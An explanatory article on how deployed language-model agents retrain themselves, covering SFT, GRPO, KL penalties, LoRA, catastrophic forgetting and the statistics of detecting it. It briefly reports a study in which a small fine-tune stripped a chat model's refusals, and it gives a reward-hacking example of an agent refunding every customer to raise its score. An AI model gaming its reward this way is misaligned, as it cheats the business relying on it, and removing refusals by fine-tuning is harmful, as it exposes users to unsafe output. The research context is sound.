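# Forgetting and compute cost when language-model agents retrain themselves

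## How a deployed agent retrains itself

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program gives the model instructions and tools so that it can, for example, search a customer database, run code or send an email. The model then reads the result and chooses the next step. Most developers train the model, release the agent, and leave the model unchanged until they replace it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that an agent that works out a difficult request today will therefore start from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow.

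One solution is to retrain the model. The developer, or a program the developer has set up, uses a record of the agent's actions to work out which attempts went well, then trains the model on them. Researchers call an agent that changes through its own experience self-improving or self-evolving. The approach has two persistent problems: training a neural network on something new can damage its existing abilities, and each round of training uses computing power, sometimes a great deal.

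### Weights and scaffold

A survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divides an agent into two parts. The first is the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The second is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, stored memory, tools and control logic (such as a rule for passing a case to a human). Ren and colleagues count only lasting changes to the weights or the scaffold as self-improvement. The running conversation also affects what the agent does, but it doesn't count because it disappears when the task ends. If a customer writes "no, the blue one", the agent adjusts, but it doesn't keep the correction for the next customer.

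An agent can edit much of its scaffold directly, by writing a note to its memory or rewriting its own instructions. *Learning on the Job* takes this approach, storing lessons as text while the model's weights stay fixed. To change the weights, the agent supplies experience, and separate training software uses it to compute new weights. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more costly, with stable effects across all of the model's behaviour, and scaffold edits as faster and easier to reverse. An agent can remove a bad lesson from its memory by deleting the note, but a bad weight update isn't stored separately inside the model, so the usual remedy is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the earlier weights.

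### One update cycle

Suppose that a retailer runs a customer-service agent and wants it to handle complaints about late parcels better.

The cycle begins with rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. The developer can take them from the logs of real conversations or have the agent work through invented cases. Each real conversation happens only once, and Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) observe in *CLaaS* that nobody can easily reset the real world to let the agent try the same situation again. A training method that compares several attempts at the same customer complaint therefore needs a simulated customer, which may differ from real customers.

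The next step is scoring. *Learning on the Job* lists signals that many businesses already have: whether the customer accepted the solution, whether a human worker had to edit the draft before sending it, and whether the result passed compliance checks. For coding agents, the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) mentions the rate at which programmers accept suggestions. A developer chooses the signal and writes the code that converts it into a numerical reward. The choice matters because training will favour whatever behaviour increases the reward. For example, if the reward depended only on customer acceptance, an agent that refunded every customer would score very well.

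The pipeline then either keeps only the good attempts or keeps them all and counts some more heavily than others. Training software on separate machines computes how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the loss, a number that is lower the better the model does what it is being trained to do. The software then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Many such steps produce a new checkpoint. The developer's test programs run the checkpoint on parcel complaints it has not seen and on regression tests, which check that it still does what the previous version did. If the results are acceptable, the developer releases the checkpoint, and the next cycle can collect attempts from it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can go through this cycle and release a version of its Composer model every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving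 Composer through real-time RL*.

In this cycle the agent produces the attempts, and people and ordinary software do nearly everything else, so "self-improvement" in practice mostly means an automated pipeline with a developer in charge. In a typical commercial case, the developer of the customer-service agent Fin aimed to have it learn from every successful resolution and assigned the work to an in-house group that trains custom models. The company trains on deidentified records of past conversations. According to Fin's product page, it excludes some existing customers, including those with workspaces hosted in the European Union or Australia and those who had already opted out. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define self-evolution more strictly in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*: updates must come from the agent's experience, must last, and must involve some exploration or learning that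 the system itself starts. They acknowledge that full autonomy, with no human intervention, is a goal rather than the norm.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model imitate example outputs. Write x for the prompt, y for the example answer and p for the probability that the model assigns. The loss for one example is

SFT loss = −[log p(first token of y, given x) + log p(second token, given x and the first) + …]

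Each term is small when the model assigns the right token a high probability and large when it assigns a low one. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The examples may come from human staff, a stronger model, or the agent's own successes. Developers select these successes by rejection sampling, in which they have the agent generate many attempts, keep those that pass a check, and train it to imitate them.

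Reinforcement learning (RL) uses attempts by the model under training, including the failures. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the two losses side by side, and in their form the RL loss is

RL loss = −average of [A(x, y) × log p(y, given x)], over answers y that the model itself generates

The advantage A measures how much better or worse an attempt did than other attempts at the same prompt. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The SFT and RL formulas differ only in where the answers come from and how they are weighted. SFT takes answers from a fixed collection and weights them equally, while RL takes them from the model and weights each by its advantage.

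Developers commonly use both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes four stages in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. The model first learned to imitate more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples, and then went through a long run of RL. It then had a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples built by rejection sampling from the RL checkpoint, followed by a final round of RL. The second round of SFT was already retraining on the model's own experience, although it took place before release.

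### A GRPO calculation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the RL method behind much of the research on forgetting. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematics problems. Some earlier methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an attempt ought to be. GRPO generates a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the standard:

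advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the retailer's agent makes four attempts at one parcel complaint, and a checker gives 1 for a correct resolution and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards might be 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
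|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The update makes the first and fourth attempts more likely and the other two less likely. The exact advantages depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, a convention that *OR Else* (2026) highlights. Dividing the summed squares by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, gives advantages of about ±0.87.

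If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rare. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of the method, because the computer generates four attempts and the model learns nothing from their rewards. It happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Basic GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so when a conversation goes wrong, a sensible database search earlier in it becomes less likely along with the mistake.

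### On-policy data and KL divergence

Training data is on-policy when the current version of the model generated it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions; here it means the model. If Monday's checkpoint handles a thousand complaints and the developer trains it on those conversations once, the data is on-policy. That update changes the model slightly, so a second training pass over the same conversations would be a little off-policy. Transcripts written by human staff are off-policy from the start.

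The difference between training on the starting model's answers and training on fresh ones grows as training goes on. Shao and colleagues used rejection sampling to train a small model, with 1.3 billion weights, in two ways. One run imitated correct answers from the starting model, and the other imitated correct answers generated by the model as it changed. The runs did about equally well early on, when the trained model was still much like the starting model, but the run with fresh answers was clearly ahead later.

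To say how far a model has moved, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same options,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over the options of P × log(P / Q)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetrical, so a figure means little without its direction. Suppose the old model responded to a certain complaint by offering a refund half the time and calling a human half the time, and the retrained model offers a refund 90% of the time and calls a human 10% of the time. Then KL(new‖old) is 0.37 and KL(old‖new) is 0.51. If the retrained model instead calls a human only once in a thousand cases, KL(new‖old) rises to 0.69 and KL(old‖new) rises to 2.76. KL(old‖new) rises more because it averages over the old model's behaviour, so it reacts strongly when an old behaviour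 nearly vanishes.

SFT and RL with a KL penalty minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. Wolfe explains in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising KL(examples‖model), which forces the model to give some probability to everything in the examples. The RL objective amounts to minimising KL(model‖target), where the target is an ideal high-reward distribution, which lets the model concentrate on a few good answers and ignore others.

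The KL penalty is an optional term in the RL loss, equal to a constant β times KL(trained model‖reference model). The reference is normally the model before training, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to it. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. The repeated version of their method resets the reference to the current model at the start of every round, so the penalty keeps the model close to where that round began rather than to the original model.

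### LoRA adapters

With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, a developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training changes about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

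On GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the saved file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The developer can merge an adapter into the main weights, so that the model runs no slower, and subtract it later. A self-improving agent's update is therefore about as easy to remove as a note in its memory, if the developer has kept the adapter.

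Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a reason why such a small adapter is often enough, at least for RL. An SFT example provides information in every token, whereas an RL rollout provides roughly one bit, good or bad, however long it is. In one of the company's experiments, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided some 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model had 3 million weights. With well-chosen settings, LoRA matched full training in the company's RL runs. It fell behind in supervised training when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity.

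### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the classic demonstration, a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of the old sums correctly. People also forget old material when they learn new material, but the loss was gradual in the human memory experiments that inspired this work. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt losses in networks of other sizes and types.

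Both papers traced the forgetting to neural networks' use of a single set of weights to store everything. This makes the networks useful because they can apply what they learned from one case to another, but it also means that a change made for the new sums disturbs the old ones. French presents this as an extreme form of the stability–plasticity problem, which is how to build a system that can take in new things without being disrupted by them. He also reports an early finding that networks that seemed to have lost everything could sometimes relearn the old material very quickly. This suggests that part of it had survived, though later work found deeper losses too.

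Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, extended research on forgetting to deep networks. They trained networks on a series of image-recognition tasks and, separately, on sets of ten Atari games. With ordinary training, an agent that moved from game to game never learned to play more than one. On the image tasks, holding every weight near its old value protected an earlier task, but the weights could not then change enough to learn the next one. Their solution, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how important each weight was for the old task and most strongly resists changes to the important ones. With EWC, the agents learned to play several games.

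Language models also forget. When Shao and colleagues trained a small one on 400 billion tokens of code, it solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. After a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics, it solved 12.2%, the same as before either stage. Training on the code and mathematics mixed together gave 29.3%. But without tools, the mixed model correctly answered 17.6% of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 21.9% for the model trained on code and then mathematics. The researchers suspected that a model of that size could not fully absorb both.

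### Forgetting and cost pull against each other

A self-retraining agent uses compute when the model generates attempts, the software changes the weights, the developer tests the result and the new version serves users. In RL, generation alone can take a lot of compute. Shao and colleagues had about 144,000 training questions and drew 64 attempts for each question they used, so one pass through the whole set would take some 9.2 million attempts. Each attempt was an answer to a mathematics problem, capped at 1,024 tokens. An agent's attempt may include many tool calls and run far longer.

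Several ways of protecting old abilities require additional compute. Replay mixes old data into the new training, so the computer must process extra tokens at every update. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the stored material must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. A KL penalty needs the reference model's probability for each token in each rollout, so a second model has to run beside the one in training. Keeping the data on-policy means generating new attempts after every change to the model. Wider regression tests catch more lost abilities but take longer to run, and *Learning on the Job* includes a fresh evaluation and safety cycle in the overhead of every weight update.

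Saving compute can make forgetting worse or harder to notice. Fallah and colleagues store rollouts and train on them more than once, which gets more learning from each attempt but lets the data drift off-policy. A developer who tests the agent only on parcel complaints will not notice that it has become worse at warranty claims. Some methods limit forgetting without much extra compute. EWC added little computation in Kirkpatrick's experiments, and a LoRA adapter reduces the compute needed for training while leaving the original weights unchanged. The agent can still get worse at old tasks, however, because they also run through the adapter's changes when it is switched on.

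## Why new training damages old abilities, and how to measure the damage

When the developer trains the retailer's agent on parcel complaints, each update is calculated from the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. This loss covers only parcel complaints, but the updates change weights that the agent also uses for warranty claims. Some of the changes may help with warranty claims, since both tasks involve looking up an order and reading a policy. Others make the agent worse at warranty claims, which researchers call interference.

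### The curvature calculation

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, derive how much damage one small update does. Their starting assumption is that earlier training has brought the weights to a local minimum of the old task's loss. This is like the bottom of a valley, where no small movement can lower the old loss any further. If the weights θ then move by a small amount Δ, a standard approximation (the Taylor expansion) gives

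old loss at (θ + Δ) ≈ old loss at θ + (slope of the old loss) · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the old loss curves upwards in each direction. At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero, so the middle term disappears. Training on the new task moves the weights by Δ = −ηg, where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. Putting this into the formula gives

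increase in old loss ≈ (η²/2) gᵀHg

Suppose a model has only two weights and H = diag(100, 1), so the old loss curves 100 times more sharply along the first weight than along the second. With η = 0.1, η²/2 is 0.005.

| New-task gradient g | gᵀHg | Increase in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.005 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 36.64 | 0.18 |

All three gradients have length 1, so each update moves the weights equally far, but the first does 100 times as much damage as the second. The third update mostly changes the less harmful second weight, but the first weight still causes 98% of the damage. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor measure of forgetting. For the same reason, elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task.

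Halving the learning rate quarters the damage done by one step. But learning the new task may then take more steps, and the damage depends on the total movement of the weights. Ten steps in the same direction move the weights ten times as far as one step and, while the approximation holds, do 100 times the damage.

The assumptions behind this formula leave out a good deal. A released model is seldom at the exact minimum for any one old task, because its training balanced many tasks. The middle term is then not zero but −η times the dot product of the old and new gradients. The update improves the old task if the two gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposite directions. This harm is proportional to η, and with small steps it outweighs the curvature term. The formula also describes a plain gradient step, whereas common training software rescales the step for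 each weight. H is also too big to write out for a large model, since a model with 8 billion weights would need 64 billion billion entries. Finally, a rise in loss doesn't translate directly into wrong answers, because a slightly less confident model may still answer every question correctly.

Yu and colleagues also tested agents that rewrite their workflows, skills or memory, and they apply the same reasoning to these agents. Text has no gradient, so the formula is only an analogy in their case.

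### Losing a behaviour, or changing it

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) treats the model's outputs as a mixture of an old behaviour, with share β, and a new behaviour, with share 1 − β. It distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. In mass forgetting, β falls to zero and the old behaviour disappears. The retailer's agent might stop passing difficult cases to a human. In old-component drift, the model still produces the old behaviour, but in an altered form. The agent might still pass those cases on but leave out the order number.

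Suppose the developer uses supervised fine-tuning with examples of the new behaviour only. In the simplest case the two behaviours never overlap and the model already performs both perfectly. The quantity that training reduces, KL(examples‖model), is then

log(1 / (1 − β))

This is 0.69 when the old behaviour has half the probability, 0.11 when it has a tenth, and 0 when it has none. Training therefore removes the old behaviour, even though nothing was wrong with it, because any probability the model gives it is taken from the examples.

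The analysis of reinforcement learning uses the opposite direction, KL(model‖target), with a target that contains the old behaviour in some share α. Training then brings the model's own share of the old behaviour, β, to α, so the old behaviour survives. It also drifts very little, because the disturbance shrinks exponentially as the old and new behaviours become more distinct.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan assume that this target includes the old behaviour. A KL penalty towards the earlier model can help to include it, but a reward for settling parcel complaints would not do so by itself. Their proofs therefore show how RL can avoid forgetting, but not that it will in a given case.

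Replay also affects the two objectives differently. If a fraction λ of the fine-tuning examples show the old behaviour, the model ends up giving that behaviour probability λ. With KL(model‖target), replay doesn't change the best solution, but it guards against small batches that happen to contain no old behaviour.

This mixture's main simplification is that it has no prompts. A real model can respond one way to parcel complaints and another way to warranty claims, so learning one response doesn't have to take probability away from the other. The theory applies best when the model can't easily tell from the prompt which behaviour is appropriate.

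### Changes inside the model

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the damage inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on science questions and examined its attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They replaced the heads' activity with activity recorded on an altered question, and searched for a small set of heads, which they call a circuit, that was enough to change the answer. In the original model, the circuit had 297 heads, about half the total.

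After two passes through the training data, the model trained with SFT still used 59.0% of the original circuit, and the one trained with RL used 72.5%. The gap was 6.3 percentage points after the first pass and 13.5 after the second. The SFT model had also concentrated the task in fewer heads, about 265 compared with about 296 for the RL model.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the RL model also forgot less, although its KL(original‖trained) was larger. This result counts against the view that KL divergence predicts forgetting, which the next section examines.

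The experiment can't establish why SFT forgets more. It covers one model, and it compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, because the researchers made the RL version by training the SFT version further. They also found the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so it is unclear how much the heads in those circuits support older abilities, such as following instructions or writing code. The paper gives circuit measurements but no table of scores for those abilities.

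### Erased or hidden

A model that fails an old test may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer use it when asked. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but the difference matters to the developer because restoring knowledge the model still has can take little compute.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how new training affects old knowledge. They used invented people so they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a new model on the biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

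To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from different stages of training, briefly retrained each copy on questions about half of the old data, and tested it on the other half. Retraining on one person's birthday can't teach a model another person's, so correct answers on the second half had to come from facts the model had kept. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy from step 150, and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. Nearly all the apparent loss was in the model's ability to answer in the expected way, which they call task alignment.

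The same pattern appeared in safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten passes of training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, it refused none. Ten passes over ten examples of refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that both the damage and the recovery are quick because task alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and the rest of the answer follows from those.

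Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a more detailed explanation. They also used invented biographies, split into groups A and B. The two groups' answers came from separate lists, so no hometown in group A appeared in group B. After the model had learned both groups, they trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall partly recovered as the model learned them, even though the new training included nothing from group A, and then declined slowly without recovering again.

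The model processes all questions about hometowns in a similar way, so early training on the new people moved its internal state for every such question in the same direction, towards the answers in list B. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They attribute the recovery to normalisation, a step in these networks that holds the overall size of the internal state constant. As the common shift grows, it leaves less room for the information that identifies each person. The model can't learn to tell the new people apart without that information, so further training eventually reverses the shift. The slow decline happens because small, separate changes to individual facts accumulate.

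They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, and tracked its recall of real facts it had answered correctly. When they trained it on invented people with random employers and cities, recall collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined, as before. But recall never recovered when the training data was real products and their manufacturers. Their explanation is that a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't undo it.

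Even then, most of the old facts were still stored in the model. Palit and colleagues removed the single strongest direction of change from the update to each weight matrix, and the model could again recall most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were equally accurate on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones.

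Apart from the safety example, all of this evidence on hidden knowledge concerns facts. A skill such as planning a series of tool calls is harder to test, because practice on some old tasks could reteach the skill instead of uncovering it. The results also give developers little reason to wait for a recovery. Parcel complaints have a lot in common, so they are probably more like the products than like the invented people.

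### Setting up the test

To measure forgetting, a developer first has to choose which old abilities to test. For the retailer's agent, these would include warranty claims, refund rules, correct tool calls and refusing to reveal another customer's address. The tests should also cover general abilities, because training can damage abilities that have little to do with the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues chose tests of common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and programming for this reason. The test items must stay out of the training data, or the agent may memorise them.

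The next step is to run the current checkpoint on every item twice and save each result, along with the prompts, tools and settings. Comparing the two runs shows how many results change without any training. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when it processes a request alongside different ones, even with random sampling switched off. It cites work on reasoning models in which harmless differences like these changed accuracy by up to 9%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison as a null test of its method, which is faulty if it reports a difference between two samples from the same model.

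After each update, the developer runs the new checkpoint on the same items under the same conditions. The simplest measure of forgetting is the old score minus the new one. To combine several abilities, Yu and colleagues take a weighted average of the losses on the old tasks and say the agent has eroded if an update increases that average. Someone has to choose the weights. A 5-point fall in protecting customers' addresses may matter far more than a 5-point gain in tone, but the two would cancel out in an equally weighted average of accuracy.

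### Counting the items that change

An average also hides changes within a single test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare results item by item and sort the items into four groups.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
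|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Retained | Forgotten |
| **Wrong before** | Gained | Still wrong |

Suppose the agent handled 80 of 100 warranty claims correctly before the update, and afterward got 6 of those 80 wrong and 4 of the other 20 right. Its score would fall from 80% to 78%. Item-level counting gives 6% forgotten and 4% gained. Harmon and colleagues call the gains backward transfer, but in older work on continual learning this term means the overall effect of new training on old tasks, positive or negative.

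Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. A model may guess correctly before the update and incorrectly afterwards without having forgotten anything. If a question has k options and the model guesses evenly among them whenever it doesn't know the answer, the expected share of these false losses is

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%. If 10% of the items went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, corrected forgetting is 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which doesn't match their formula.) The correction for gains is the same, so subtracting both leaves the net change as it was. Harmon and colleagues also calculate how much the model could have forgotten. In this example, it initially knew about 73% of the answers without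 guessing, so it lost roughly a ninth of them.

The correction for guessing assumes that the two guesses are independent and that the model favours no option. It doesn't remove all noise, so comparing two runs of the same model is still useful. Most agent tasks have no fixed options, so they don't need the correction.

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks. Each pair is one model before and after a stage of training. The table gives the corrected totals for some of the models released in 2025.

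| Model (billions of weights) | Training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32) | Large-scale RL | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| LIMO (32) | Small reasoning dataset | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| s1.1 (32) | Small reasoning dataset | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| s1.1 (7) | Small reasoning dataset | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| QwQ (32) | Reasoning training from a base model | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| OpenThinker3 (7) | Large, broad reasoning dataset | 8.4% | 9.7% |
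| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7) | Large programming dataset | 17.7% | 6.7% |

OpenThinker3's losses and gains nearly cancel out, so the forgetting would be easy to miss from its average score alone. Larger models usually forgot less, as the two versions of s1.1 illustrate. Models trained on narrow data tended to forget more, though Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for large datasets. INTELLECT-2 had a low forgetting score, but it also improved very little on the mathematics it was trained for, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training had barely changed it. A forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without the score on the new task.

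The losses also varied by subject. QwQ forgot 1.5% of the mathematics items and 15.7% of the items in a category called culture. That category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so the second figure is weak evidence about culture more broadly.

Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than they expected from earlier studies. Most of their models had been trained once by the developers, often on carefully prepared data. An agent that retrains every week on a narrow set of customer conversations may forget more.

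Some of the measured forgetting came from answers in the wrong format. When the options in a question were numbers, the models trained on programming data sometimes answered with the number instead of the letter, or put the answer inside a block of code. In another test, specialised coding models seemed to have forgotten a lot when given only the question, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples. These results suggest that rerunning failed items with examples in the prompt is a simple way to check for knowledge the first test missed. If the agent then succeeds, the knowledge is still there. The original failure still counts, however, because a tool call in the wrong format doesn't work even when the model has the relevant knowledge.

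### How many items are enough

Small tests can't reliably detect small losses. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. The number of items needed depends on how the developer compares the models.

Suppose the agent's accuracy is 80% and the developer wants to detect a fall of 2 points. Two conventional standards apply. The 5% level means that the test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases when nothing has changed. A power of 80% means that it detects a real 2-point fall four times out of five. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number as

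n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (size of the fall)²

The first bracket comes from the two standards, and its square is about 7.85. The variance measures how much the difference between the two models varies from item to item.

If each model answers its own separate set of items, the two variances add up. At 80% accuracy each is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.32. Then n = 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.02², or about 6,300 items per model. (Using the second model's expected accuracy of 78% raises this to about 6,500.)

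If both models answer the same items, many of the differences disappear, since an easy item is easy for both. Only the items that change matter. Kübler and colleagues give the variance in this case as

share turning wrong + share turning right − (difference between them)²

If 6% of answers turn wrong and 4% turn right, the variance of the per-question difference is 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0996. The required number of questions falls by more than two-thirds, to about 1,950. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that it reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction is greater if an updated agent and its predecessor agree more often than two unrelated models do, as they may well.

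The number of items needed depends on how many answers change. If 11% turned wrong and 9% turned right, the fall would still be 2 points, but the test would need about 3,900 items. With 3% and 1%, it would need fewer than 800. Running the unchanged model twice gives a first estimate of how often answers change. Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with standard calculators. Several return a figure for independent samples, and users who then apply the usual adjustment for shared items get only half the number they need.

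Kübler and colleagues judge the result with an adaptation of McNemar's test, a 1947 method that ignores every item on which the two models agree. If the update did no overall harm, the items that changed should be as likely to turn right as to turn wrong, like tosses of a fair coin. In the example with 100 warranty claims, 6 turned wrong and 4 turned right. A fair coin gives 6 or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time, so this is no evidence of damage. With 1,950 items and the same percentages, 117 would turn wrong and 78 right. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, happens by chance about once in 200 tests. A developer who only wants to detect losses can use a one-sided version of the test, which lowers the required number of items to about 1,540.

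Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping test items whose results are unlikely to change, since they use compute and add no information. This cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the items whose results changed. But they studied models compressed to run more efficiently, where the changes are small. Retraining can cause sudden failures on easy tasks, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so a test for forgetting should keep some easy items.

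These calculations treat every item as separate evidence, so ten rewordings of one complaint, or ten attempts at it, don't count as ten items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions with all their rewordings. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the benchmark could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a top-ten ranking, up from four.

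Testing many abilities also makes false alarms more likely. If an update did no harm, ten independent tests at the 5% level still have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Using a 0.5% level for each test brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but each ability then needs about 3,300 items instead of 1,950. Testing ten abilities would therefore take about 33,000 agent runs after every update.

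Detecting a half-point fall takes over 31,000 test items if the results change on about 10% of them, so a developer could approve four updates in a row that each cause such a fall without noticing that the agent had lost 2 points. Comparing each new checkpoint with the original release, as well as with the previous version, makes the accumulated loss much easier to detect.

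## Training on demonstrations or by reinforcement learning: which forgets more

The retailer can teach its agent to handle parcel complaints by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or by reinforcement learning (RL). Studies comparing the two have consistently found that RL damages old abilities less on average. They disagree about why and about whether the damage from RL is small enough to ignore.

### Matching models on what they learned

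Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool calls. Their RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts, paired with example answers. For mathematics, the researchers drew up to 16 answers per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that was correct. They did the same for chemistry with GPT-4o. The SFT models therefore imitated a different and stronger model. In a fourth experiment, the robot-control model OpenVLA learned to pick up a can, and the researchers checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

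A model that learns little usually forgets little, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best old-task score that each method achieved at each level of new-task accuracy. To do this, they trained dozens of models. They tried five learning rates for each method, and for SFT they also varied the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the learning-rate schedule. For the language models, the old-task score came from six public tests of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

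Old scores hardly changed as RL improved performance on the new task, but they fell with SFT. In mathematics, even a small SFT gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in old scores. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost them quickly as they approached the highest accuracy.

The researchers repeated the chemistry SFT runs on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights. These started with higher general scores but showed the same trade-off. Harmon and colleagues usually found less forgetting in larger models, but they compared released models that had not necessarily learned equal amounts.

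### Distance from the original model

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many more runs than were practical with language models, so they built a toy version with a small network. The network had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. The digit task had several right answers, since any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing, collecting about 500 results per method.

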